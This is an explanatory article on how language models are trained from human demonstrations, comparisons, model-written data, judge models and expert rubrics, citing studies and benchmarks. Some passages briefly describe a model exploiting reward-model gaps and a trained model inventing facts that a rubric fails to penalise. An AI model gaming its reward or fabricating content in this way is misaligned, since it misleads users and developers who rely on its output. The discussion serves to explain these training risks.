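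Selection also made the third version worse at writing rhyming poems, so the researchers added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training set, instead of using only the latest answers.

### Comparisons with the human originals

OpenAI's earlier projects tested models against human text. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to choose between a model's summary of a Reddit post and the one the post's author had written. Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT's answers with those of the contractors who had demonstrated how to use the browser. The table separates models trained only to imitate from models that also used comparisons. The table's WebGPT figure for imitation alone is a calculation, explained below.

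| Task | Training | How often people preferred the model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Imitation only, about 13 billion parameters | 43% |
| Summaries | Imitation, then reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion parameters | 61% |
| Summaries | Imitation, then reinforcement learning, 6.7 billion parameters | About 70% |
| Web answers | Imitation only, 175 billion parameters | About 37% (calculated) |
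| Web answers | Imitation, then the best of 64 attempts, 175 billion parameters | 56% |

People preferred summaries from a model trained with comparisons to human-written ones, but did not prefer those from a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the advantage came from length, because the models trained with comparisons wrote longer summaries. After adjusting for this, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that people would still prefer summaries from a larger model trained with comparisons to the human ones about 65% of the time. Labellers gave 45% of this larger model's summaries a perfect score, compared with 23% of the human summaries and 20% of those from a model of the same size trained only to imitate.

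The Reddit users' summaries did not set a demanding standard, since they were written for other Reddit users rather than to meet OpenAI's criteria. In one post, a young man about to go on his first date says that he and the woman will cycle to the beach and that he is nervous but excited. His own summary reads "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which could easily mislead someone who had not seen the post. The model trained only by imitation mentioned the beach but not that this was a first date. The model trained with comparisons included the first date, the cycling and his mixed feelings.

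WebGPT is a fairer test because the contractors it was compared with answered the same kind of question with the same browser, and their instructions stressed much the same qualities that the judges looked for. Its best version wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that a reward model scored highest. Judges preferred its answers to the contractors' 56% of the time, and to single answers from the model trained only to imitate the contractors 68% of the time.

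Those two results give a rough estimate of how the imitation-only model would have compared with the contractors. The reward-model formula converts a 56% preference into a lead of ln(0.56 / 0.44), or 0.24 points, and a 68% preference into a lead of 0.75. This puts the imitation-only model about 0.51 points behind the contractors, so judges should prefer its answers to theirs about 37% of the time. The estimate assumes that leads add up across different pairs of opponents, which may not be true of real preferences.

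Closing the gap with more demonstrations would have taken far more work than the comparisons did. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the reward-model score by about 0.13 points. At that rate, closing the gap would take four doublings, for a total of nearly 100,000 demonstrations. At 15 minutes each, that is about 25,000 hours of work, compared with about 3,600 hours for all the comparisons. The 25,000-hour estimate is probably too low, because the ceiling argument implies that the gains should shrink as the model approaches the contractors' level.

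A model trained by imitation can surpass its examples, at least when the examples are poor, and one did so at summarising news. Stiennon and colleagues report that T5, a model fine-tuned on a standard set of news summaries, produced better summaries than the human-written ones in that set, although it copied heavily from the articles. Their labellers also preferred the first three sentences of each article to the human summary.

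### How a model can cancel out its writers' mistakes

The T5 model used low-temperature sampling. Temperature is a setting, `τ`, that controls how strongly a model favours its likelier choices when it writes:

```
p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y')^(1/τ)
```

Here `p(y)` is the probability the model learned for answer `y`, and the sum runs over all possible answers. At a temperature of 1, the model gives answers at the rates it learned, which is a premise of the ceiling argument. As the temperature falls towards zero, its chance of giving the most likely answer rises towards 1.

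In an invented example, 60% of writers answer each question correctly, and the other 40% are split evenly among four different mistakes, 10% each. In a second case, 60% of writers make the same mistake and the other 40% are right. The table shows how often a model that imitated each group perfectly would be right.

| Temperature | 60% right, mistakes scattered | 60% share one mistake |
|---|---|---|
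| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Sampling from a model at a low temperature works like taking a majority vote among the people who wrote its examples. If the writers get different questions wrong, each might score 60% while the model scores 100%. But if the same 60% of writers are right every time, the model only matches those writers.

The right answer can be the most common one without a majority. Suppose one writer in three knows the answer to a question with ten options, and the other two guess at random. The correct option then gets 40% of the answers, while each wrong option gets less than 7%. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for writers who are each perfect in one area and guess at random everywhere else.

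But many people who don't know something believe the same myth, so their guesses are rarely random. Nakano and colleagues call the resulting errors "imitative falsehoods" because the training objective encourages a model to repeat them. For example, GPT-3's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror was seven years of bad luck. A majority of mistaken labellers had a similar effect in the PIQA experiment.

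Long answers cause another difficulty, because writers who agree on the facts will word them differently. Suppose 60% of writers give the right explanation in six different wordings, each with a 10% share, while 40% copy the same incorrect sentence from a website. The incorrect sentence is the most likely answer, even though most writers were right. A language model chooses one token at a time, so correct wordings that share an opening may combine some of their shares, but the result still depends on wording as well as on how many writers were right.

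This may be one reason why the imitation-only models did poorly on Reddit summaries. Stiennon and colleagues sampled from all their models at a temperature of zero, which had worked better than higher temperatures, but people still preferred the human summaries to those from the imitation-only models. Nakano and colleagues mention the possibility that a less noisy imitation-only model could outperform its demonstrators. They found that tuning the temperature and the number of epochs closed much of the original gap between their imitation-only model and the one trained with reinforcement learning.

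### Chess models trained on weak players

Chess suits a majority vote much better than essays do, because a position allows only a limited number of moves and some are clearly better than others. Zhang and colleagues trained several small language models, with 50 million parameters each, on games played on the website Lichess in 2023. They drew on a database of about a billion games and kept only those by players rated no higher than 1000 for one model, 1300 for another, and 1500 for a third.

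Each model learned to continue a written record of moves, one character at a time, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then had each model play 300 games against three strengths of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of around 1500. They lost this advantage at higher temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the best of those players at any setting.

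To see where the improvement came from, the researchers analysed 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players. For each position, they compared the move it had made at a low temperature with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95%, by Stockfish's estimate, with gains of more than five points in some positions. The model's move matched Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at a temperature of 1. One would expect this pattern if players usually choose reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, each in a different way.

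Zhang and colleagues think that the third model failed because stronger players' moves vary less. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, moves varied most in the games limited to 1000 and least in those limited to 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated one who makes random slips, but that more than carelessness separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. Players rated 1500 presumably share gaps in their understanding, which a vote among them can't fill.

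This explanation is plausible, but three models are not much evidence for it. A simpler possibility is that a model this small, playing without a board, can't get much beyond 1500 whoever it learns from. Training larger models on the same games would help tell the two explanations apart.

The researchers also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. They describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say their results give no reason to think a model could find solutions beyond human experts. Their chess result shows that a model can play better than the best individual player it learned from, but the model still depends on moves that those players were already making.

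Thousands of players may have faced the same chess opening, but a prompt in a set of demonstrations usually has only one written answer, so the vote among writers is less direct. Shared instructions weaken the vote further because they make the writers' remaining mistakes more alike.

### Treating every demonstration as a winner

Some researchers have tried to get more from the same demonstrations by turning them into comparisons. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduce a method called SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. A model that has already been through SFT answers the prompts in its own training set. A new version then learns to favour the original answers over these attempts, and the process repeats with the new version writing the attempts.

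SPIN's loss closely resembles that of direct preference optimisation. For one prompt, that loss is

```
−log σ( α log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − α log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )
```

In this use, `y_w` is the demonstration and `y_l` is the model's own attempt. `π_ref` is a copy of the model that SPIN keeps fixed during each round and updates afterward, and `α` controls how closely the new model stays to that copy. The loss falls when the demonstration gains probability relative to the attempt.

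Chen and colleagues give an example about how people commute in Southampton. The target answer starts with a disclaimer about having no current data, then suggests that buses have historically been the most popular choice. The model's own answer confidently gives exact percentages for cars and public transport. Ordinary SFT would raise the probability of the target answer, whereas SPIN also directly lowers the probability of the model's own answer.

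SPIN trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 of the examples from its earlier SFT. The model's average score on a group of standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 out of 10. Further SFT on the same dataset produced no improvement or made the model worse.

This shows that SFT had left something in the data unused. But Chen and colleagues also prove that training reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the target answers. At that point the two can't be told apart, so further training doesn't improve the model. SPIN can therefore bring a model closer to the quality of its examples than SFT does, but not beyond it.

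The experiment provides little evidence about human writers in any case. Although Chen and colleagues describe the target answers as human-annotated, the dataset, UltraChat, consists of conversations generated with ChatGPT.

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to fewer than ten demonstrations from a single person. Its method, DITTO, begins with a little SFT. The model then alternates between writing several attempts at each prompt and training on comparisons. The comparisons rank the person's demonstrations above all of the model's attempts, and later attempts above earlier ones.

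In each batch, 70% of the comparisons pair a demonstration with one of the latest attempts, 20% pair a demonstration with an older attempt, and 10% pair a newer attempt with an older one. For example, if the model makes ten attempts at each of seven prompts, the seven demonstrations yield 70 comparisons in the first round alone, and the person doesn't have to judge any of them.

DITTO's average win rate on articles, emails and blog posts by particular authors was 11 percentage points higher than SFT's and about 20 points higher than SPIN's. In a study where 16 people edited emails written by GPT-4 until they were satisfied, its win rate was 12 points higher than SFT's. Both comparisons were with other ways of adapting a model, so they suggest that DITTO captures a person's preferences better than those methods do, but they don't show that it writes better emails than the person does.

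Shaikh and colleagues do prove that DITTO can exceed the demonstrator under certain conditions. Surpassing the demonstrations is guaranteed if

```
J(π*) − R_demo > α · KL(π̂ ‖ π*) − α · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref)
```

`R_demo` is the average quality of the demonstrations, by the person's own standards. `π*` is the best model training could produce, and `J(π*)` is its quality minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, `π_ref`. `π̂` is the model DITTO produces. The condition is easier to meet if the demonstrations leave plenty of room for improvement, or if DITTO gets close to the best model.

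But DITTO assumes that the demonstrator writes the best possible answers, so it ranks those answers first. If that assumption held exactly, no model could do better on average. And if the model wrote something better than a demonstration, DITTO would still rank it lower. A model can still surpass the demonstrator by learning what separates good answers from bad ones and going further in the same direction. For instance, if someone's emails are all shorter and plainer than the model's attempts, the model might learn to write emails even shorter and plainer than the person's. This would be an improvement only if the person wanted emails like that and hadn't managed to write them.

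### Reasoning without human examples

Comparisons depend on someone's judgement of quality, but a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek used such checks to train a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, starting from a base model with no SFT stage. The model wrote out its reasoning, with no labeller showing it how, and earned a reward for reaching the right answer and for using the required format.

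DeepSeek's researchers argue that human-written reasoning may limit what a model explores. A person who writes a solution usually leaves out false starts and checks, so a model trained on such solutions learns to move straight to a conclusion. That may be a poor approach for a model that has time to try several methods. Rewarding the final answer makes any route that reaches it more likely, including one that a human mathematician would find odd or tedious. R1-Zero became much better at competition mathematics and learned to write longer solutions in which it rechecked its work.

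However, its reasoning was often hard to read and switched between languages. The reward for a correct answer did not prevent this, because it did not depend on whether the reasoning was readable. To train R1, DeepSeek therefore began with SFT on several thousand curated examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Models generated much of that material, and people helped clean it up.

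So demonstrations were still useful for making the reasoning readable, even though the model could improve at mathematics without them. R1-Zero's gains are strong evidence against a ceiling on models trained with checkable rewards, but not against a ceiling on imitation, because the gains did not come from imitation. The base model's pretraining data also included a great deal of human mathematics. And the method has no obvious equivalent for a condolence letter, which a program can't mark as right or wrong.

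### Comparisons with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares models with experienced professionals from 44 occupations in nine industries, on work such as sales presentations, accounting spreadsheets and production diagrams. According to Techzine's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4*, the score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work was at least as good as the professional's. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% and GPT-5.4 83%. In April 2026, Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* listed scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

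Ties count in the model's favour, so a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If 30% of comparisons were ties, for example, it would win 35% and score 65%. A score of 84.9% is well above that, and means the professional's work was better in only about 15% of comparisons. On this test, the best models had clearly surpassed the average professional, but the models' training had gone far beyond SFT, and the professionals had not necessarily written the models' demonstrations.

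OpenAI now also uses a harder internal test, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in areas such as consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. That difference doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has criticised the original GDPval for supplying all the necessary information in the prompt. In real jobs, finding that information takes much of the time. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* adds that human experts agreed with each other on only 71% of a sample of comparisons, so some of the models' wins may reflect the choice of judge.

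SemiAnalysis built its own test, GDPx, which gives a model up to eight hours to finish a job in a simulated workplace. One finance task, about a private equity deal, requires finding the relevant facts among roughly 2,000 files. The highest score was 12%, by Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Safety filters lowered some results, and GPT-6 Astra would have come first if the three fields where they interfered were excluded.

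GDPx counts completed tasks instead of comparing models with people, so a score of 12% doesn't by itself mean that professionals would do better. Tamindir also notes that the tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. Those start-ups benefit if models appear to need more expert data. Still, the contrast with GDPval is large enough to suggest that models do much better on a well-specified document than on a long job in which they first have to work out what matters.

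Creative writing has no correct answer to check, and readers disagree about what is good. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared chatbots with writers trained in graduate creative-writing programmes, who were all asked to produce short passages in the style of well-known authors. When the chatbots had only instructions and examples in the prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human writers' passages. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's books, the expert readers preferred the model's passages.

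The winning model learned by imitating authors whose books were its demonstrations. It beat people who were imitating the same authors but had not written its training data. It could do that without writing better than the authors themselves, so its win is not clear evidence that a model can surpass the people who wrote its examples.

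## Model-written answers and the work left to human writers

Once the Llama 2 team noticed that their model's answers were often as good as the annotators', they moved most of their annotation effort to comparing answers. Other developers had models write the target answers, leaving people mostly to choose and correct them. Many people now also write the criteria another model uses to grade answers.

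### Sampling, scoring and editing

Usually, one or more models answer a prompt several times. A reward model, a checking program or a person scores the answers, and the developer keeps the best one as the target for SFT. If even the best answer is poor, someone edits it. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Chinese developer Baichuan does this.

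When Baichuan collects comparisons, its three strongest models produce five answers to each prompt, at a temperature of 1 to keep them varied. A filter removes near-duplicates. A judge model, a language model with instructions for grading text, then scores the remaining answers. For essays and open questions, it rates each answer separately. For mathematics, it checks whether two answers reach the same result by similar reasoning, and it grades against a correct answer if one is on file. Baichuan drops prompts whose answers all score highly or nearly the same, and sends most of the others to annotators.

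The annotators rank the answers and rate each one for helpfulness, fluency and safety. They highlight factual and logical errors and add a note about each. If every answer to a prompt gets a low rating, the prompt goes to someone who has to repair one of them.

Ratings are necessary here because a ranking can't show whether the best answer is any good. Baichuan trains its reward model on both, with a loss for each pair of

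```
−log σ(r_w − r_l) + α · [ (r_w − s_w)² + (r_l − s_l)² ]
```

where `r_w` and `r_l` are the reward model's scores for the preferred answer and the other one, `s_w` and `s_l` are the annotators' ratings on a common scale, and `α` sets how much the ratings count. The first term is the loss from InstructGPT's reward model. It doesn't change if both scores rise by ten points, so a reward model trained on that term alone can pick the best of five answers but has no fixed level at which an answer becomes acceptable. The bracketed terms give it one. Baichuan added them for a related reason. With rankings alone, the reward model might see a smaller gap between a perfect answer and a bad one than between two bad ones, and the language model could learn to exploit that.

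How much editing remains depends on how often the model succeeds. If 20% of its answers to some kind of prompt are good enough, and its attempts are independent, all five of five attempts will fail for 33% of the prompts (0.8⁵). If only 5% are good enough, an editor will be needed for 77% of the prompts.

Baichuan also uses models to speed up the editing. An annotator may see a model's critique of an answer before revising it. Sometimes annotators list the recurring faults in a sample of the data, and a model then looks for the same faults in the rest and rewrites the answers that have them.

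Lin and colleagues at Baichuan call it "unrealistic and uneconomical" to expect annotators always to write good answers for tasks that need expertise or creativity. Baichuan instead collects advertising copy, model essays and popular posts from public sources, and has a language model write a prompt that each text would answer. This method is called instruction back-translation. The answers used for training are still written by people, though not for a chatbot. The model can also turn features of a text into constraints in the prompt, which the text already satisfies, so Baichuan doesn't have to pay someone to write an essay that meets six conditions at once.

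Mathematics makes up about 20% of Baichuan's SFT data. Existing answers often skip steps, so a model expands them into full solutions. Because some of the existing answers are wrong, Baichuan tells the model to treat each one as 95% likely to be correct, so that it can disagree when its working gives a different result.

### How much human writing remains

Human-written answers became a small part of some well-known training recipes within two years of InstructGPT. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang and colleagues started from 175 human-written tasks and had GPT-3 generate about 52,000 new instructions and answers to them. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and kept the one its reward model scored highest. Meta also added other model-generated data and small amounts of human-curated material. In the same year, NVIDIA reported that models had generated over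 98% of the data used to align Nemotron-4 340B. Human annotators supplied about 20,000 examples, half of them for SFT.

The Polish PLLuM project kept far more human work. Pęzik and colleagues divide its SFT data by origin.

| Origin | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written or adapted by people | 38,106 | 49.1% |
| Converted automatically from existing language datasets | 33,789 | 43.6% |
| Generated by models | 5,679 | 7.3% |

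The first row overstates how much people wrote from scratch. Once the team had early versions of its models, annotators talked with them and checked and corrected their replies before adding them to the dataset, and the table counts these dialogues as human-written. However, the table counts examples rather than words, and an answer converted from a dataset may be a single label, so people's share of the text could be larger than 49%.

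Up to 5,000 of the model-generated examples deal with public administration, such as applying for an identity document. One model wrote questions about passages from Polish government websites. Software then retrieved relevant documents, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 used them to answer the questions. People had less to contribute here because the facts were already in the documents.

Pęzik and colleagues limited their use of model-written answers for several reasons. Many models' licences restrict using their output to build other models. A finished assistant can also pass on its developer's political and moral preferences, and a team that always relies on answers from models never learns to commission its own. These concerns matter particularly for a publicly funded project in a language other than English. A developer without them might use much less human writing. Ichinose and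 colleagues, for instance, used no human-written answers in their 2026 experiments.

It is hard to tell where commercial developers fall between these two. Pęzik and colleagues reviewed models with publicly downloadable parameters and found that the vast majority came without their fine-tuning examples and with very little documentation of them. The contractors can't supply the missing details. One Mercor agreement, according to 凤凰网, allows them to say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* names Meta as another of Mercor's clients, but that doesn't show whose sentences became training targets.

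Spending on human work has nevertheless kept growing. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report that Handshake, a job site for graduates, now brings in nearly $1 billion a year from AI training before costs, up from $550 million. They describe the lawyers, doctors and PhD holders whose work generates such revenue as grading models' answers, so the figure doesn't measure how much people still write.

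### Errors and habits that selection keeps

Choosing among a model's answers removes many of its mistakes, but it works worst where the model is weakest. Suppose a checker passes 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the model is right 60% of the time, the share of correct answers among those that pass is

```
0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20) ≈ 0.88
```

which is a large improvement. But on a subject where the model is right only 10% of the time, the same checker produces a set in which just 35% of the answers are correct. A developer who looks only at the overall error rate could miss this, because the checker also passes fewer answers on the hard subject.

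The calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the model's, but in practice they may be correlated. A model that has learned a popular myth can repeat it in all five attempts, and a judge model trained on much the same web pages may mark it correct. Baichuan drops prompts whose answers score alike, which keeps some of these cases out of the data but also away from annotators who might have spotted the mistake.

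Selection can narrow a model's style even faster than it improves accuracy. For example, half of a model's answers might use bullet points, and the scorer might pick a bulleted answer whenever the answers are otherwise equal. With five attempts at each prompt, at least one will have bullet points 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). After one round, nearly every training answer is a list, even though the scorer's preference was mild and the original model produced both formats equally often. An editor reviewing a correct, tidy list has no reason to rewrite it as paragraphs.

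Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a Polish email in the style of GPT-4 that asks a professor for an appointment and opens by hoping that the email finds him in good health. This stock English phrase has been carried over into Polish, where it sounds unnatural. A scorer checking whether the email requests the appointment would pass it. If the developer then uses it as a demonstration, the next model learns the phrase as normal Polish.

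Hiring people doesn't fully avoid the problem, because human writers now have to learn how a chatbot is supposed to sound. Pęzik and colleagues regard this style as a new variety of language, which their annotators had to learn before they could write demonstrations. A person imitating a chatbot may contribute more accurate facts and better Polish, but the writing may be less varied than one would expect from a human author.

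Baichuan tries to preserve several styles by naming the desired style in the prompt. Some users want a short, direct answer and others want detail under headings. If both kinds of answer follow identical prompts, the training loss favours a mixture of the two, and later selection may remove one of them. Adding "answer briefly" to one prompt and "give a structured explanation" to the other lets the model learn both styles and switch between them on request.

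### Judge models and human reference answers

Automatic selection is also likely to discard human-written answers whenever they compete with model-written ones. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had judge models choose between the two kinds of answer, and every judge strongly favoured the model-written ones. Most of the human answers came from No Robots, Hugging Face's set of paid demonstrations.

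The models' answers may have been better, so this alone doesn't show that the judges were biased. It would be a problem if people had chosen differently. There is some reason to worry, because GPT-4o had preferred LIMA's wrong but well-organised answers to mathematics problems over terse correct ones.

Lyu and colleagues therefore tested how well judges agreed with people, and whether seeing a human-written answer helped. They collected answers from 32 models to 438 prompts in 11 categories. For each prompt, they chose four of these answers and paired each with an answer from the largest Llama 3.1 model. Four people judged each of the 1,752 pairs without seeing the human-written answer. The researchers then measured how often a judge's choice matched the most common choice among three of the four people, averaging over the four possible groups of three.

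| Judge | Agreement without a human answer | Agreement with a human answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.1, smallest version | 58.7% | 56.8% |
| The fourth person | 67.0% | – |

Choosing at random gave 48.2% and a person reached only 67.0%, so a gain of two or three points is worth having. The smallest model got worse, and Lyu and colleagues suspect it wasn't capable enough to use the extra answer properly. Model-written reference answers helped the judges less than human-written ones, so the benefit doesn't come only from having something to compare with.

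The average hides large differences between tasks. With a human answer to consult, the 70-billion-parameter Llama improved by 8.2 points on questions about a supplied passage and by 6.2 on generation, but it lost 5.0 on fact checking and 3.2 on open questions. The number of acceptable answers doesn't fully explain these differences, because the reference helped with generation, where many answers are acceptable. A developer would have to test each category, as Lyu and colleagues did. They reached 69.4% by using the best method for each category, but they chose the methods on the same pairs they used for scoring, which probably inflates the result a little.

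They also tried doing without a judge and picking the answer from whichever model gave the human-written text a higher probability, which is roughly what SFT raises. This agreed with people just 50.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The human-written text was much more useful when a judge could read it.

These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may favour model text more or less strongly. A developer can measure this preference by mixing human-written answers into the candidates and comparing a judge's choices with people's.

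### What experts write now

For many kinds of professional work, developers want people to supply judgement as well as text. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* reproduces part of Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next*, the English original of the report on Katya's work at Mercor. Dzieza explains that training on graded answers had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. There is no comparable check for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies paid professionals billions of dollars to write down in detail what makes such work good.

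Such a list of criteria is called a rubric. On Katya's first project, the same people wrote the prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, but other projects divide the work. According to 凤凰网, some people write rubrics and others grade them. Another group uses a rubric to grade a chatbot's answers, and another is given a finished rubric and writes a "golden output", an answer that meets it.

El Cronista describes the work of Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who belongs to a team of 40 that writes prompts based on invented families. One prompt asks for the social and developmental history of a primary-school pupil who needs an individual education plan. The attached file contains notes from interviews with the child and the parents, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers. A social worker's experience helps in writing the prompts, because the writer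 has to know what such a file contains and what a school would ask for.

Some clients also pay for reasoning traces, in which the writer explains every step towards the ideal answer in the style of a chatbot's reasoning. These traces could supply the false starts and checks that human-written solutions usually leave out. Baichuan found that on hard puzzles, such as number sequences, training on answers that omit the intermediate attempts can make a model worse.

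Developers also try to avoid paying for answers that a model can already write. Before contractors write a rubric, they may have to produce "stumpers", requests on which the current model fails. These can be hard to find because a model's abilities are uneven. A model that solves advanced physics problems may still tell a passenger to change between two train lines that never meet. For larger stumpers, teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers act out a business for days. They might create a hundred or more emails, meeting notes and forecasts about a mining company that is considering data centres. A different team then uses this material to look for tasks that the model fails.

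This is an efficient way to find gaps, but the contractor's job gets harder as models improve. One retail expert had to write prompts for stock-management dashboards that a model would fail to build. Her time for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She eventually turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they would fail. Then she had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

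### What a rubric adds to an ideal answer

In its simplest form, a rubric consists of yes-or-no criteria, each worth some number of points. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

```
score = Σ w_k · c_k / Σ w_k
```

where `w_k` is the number of points for criterion `k`, and `c_k` is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning can use this score as its reward. The table shows an invented rubric for a task like Kozak's, with three answers.

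| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the child's homes in order | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separates the mother's account from the school's records | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Includes the hearing problem from the medical report | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers no diagnosis of its own | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An expert's ideal answer would also separate the mother's account from the records, perhaps with the words "according to his mother". Under SFT, those words are a few tokens among several hundred, and nothing marks them as more important than the choice of heading. The rubric assigns three of its ten points to making this distinction. An answer with a quite different layout can still get full marks under the rubric, although the SFT loss would penalise it. Once the expert has written the rubric, a judge can apply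 it to thousands of answers that the expert never sees.

Answer C is identical to B except for an added paragraph about the father's arrest, which the model made up. An expert reading C would notice this at once, but no criterion covers it, so C scores as highly as B and training does not discourage the invention. The rubric's author could add a line about unsupported claims, but nobody can list every possible fault in advance, and a quality such as tact is hard to break into yes-or-no questions. The judge can also misapply a well-written criterion.

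Like comparisons, a rubric is of little use for teaching something the model never does. If eight attempts all fail to separate the mother's account from the records, they all lose the same three points. This is a good reason to buy an ideal answer as well. It also tests the rubric, because if an expert's answer doesn't get full marks, the answer or the rubric needs correcting.

*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small test of training on expert-curated rubrics, using 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria each. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, already tuned to follow instructions, was trained on 80% of the prompts, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Over 50 training steps, each with eight answers to each of 32 prompts, the judge graded about 12,800 answers for roughly $12, which would pay an expert on $100 an hour for about seven minutes.

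On the 81 prompts held back from training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. If the criteria count equally, that is about one more criterion met for every three or four prompts. Even this modest gain is probably overstated, because it comes from the best of ten versions of the model, chosen by their scores on those same 81 prompts. The training score peaked in the third pass through the data and then fell, so more training on the same rubrics wasn't helping. The finding that the judge is cheap is more solid than the finding that scores improved.

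Unlike *Autorubric*, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compared rubrics with ideal answers, using questions in medicine and science. Each model's reward came from a judge's ratings of its answers. The judge gave one model's answers an overall rating, did the same for a second model while also seeing a reference answer, and used a rubric for a third. The rubric consistently beat the plain rating, but its advantage over the reference answer was small.

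Stronger language models wrote the rubrics in that study from the reference answers. Most of the information in the rubrics was therefore probably in those answers already, and the gain came from restating it as separate criteria. An expert might add priorities or warnings that no single answer reveals, but the comparison doesn't measure how much those would help. Brendan Foody presumably thinks they would help a lot, though he has a commercial interest as chief executive of Mercor, which sells rubrics. His Conversations with Tyler interview, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, covers why AI labs need rubrics more than raw text.

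Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that clients use contractors' rubrics to evaluate models as well as to train them. A developer who used the same rubric for both would learn little from a high score, because a model trained to meet a list of criteria will do well on that list whether or not its work has improved in other ways. Testing the model with separate rubrics from different experts would be better.

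Having models write the rubrics would save money, but the models still seem to need a good answer to work from. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, rubrics written without a reference answer matched human preferences less accurately than those written with one.
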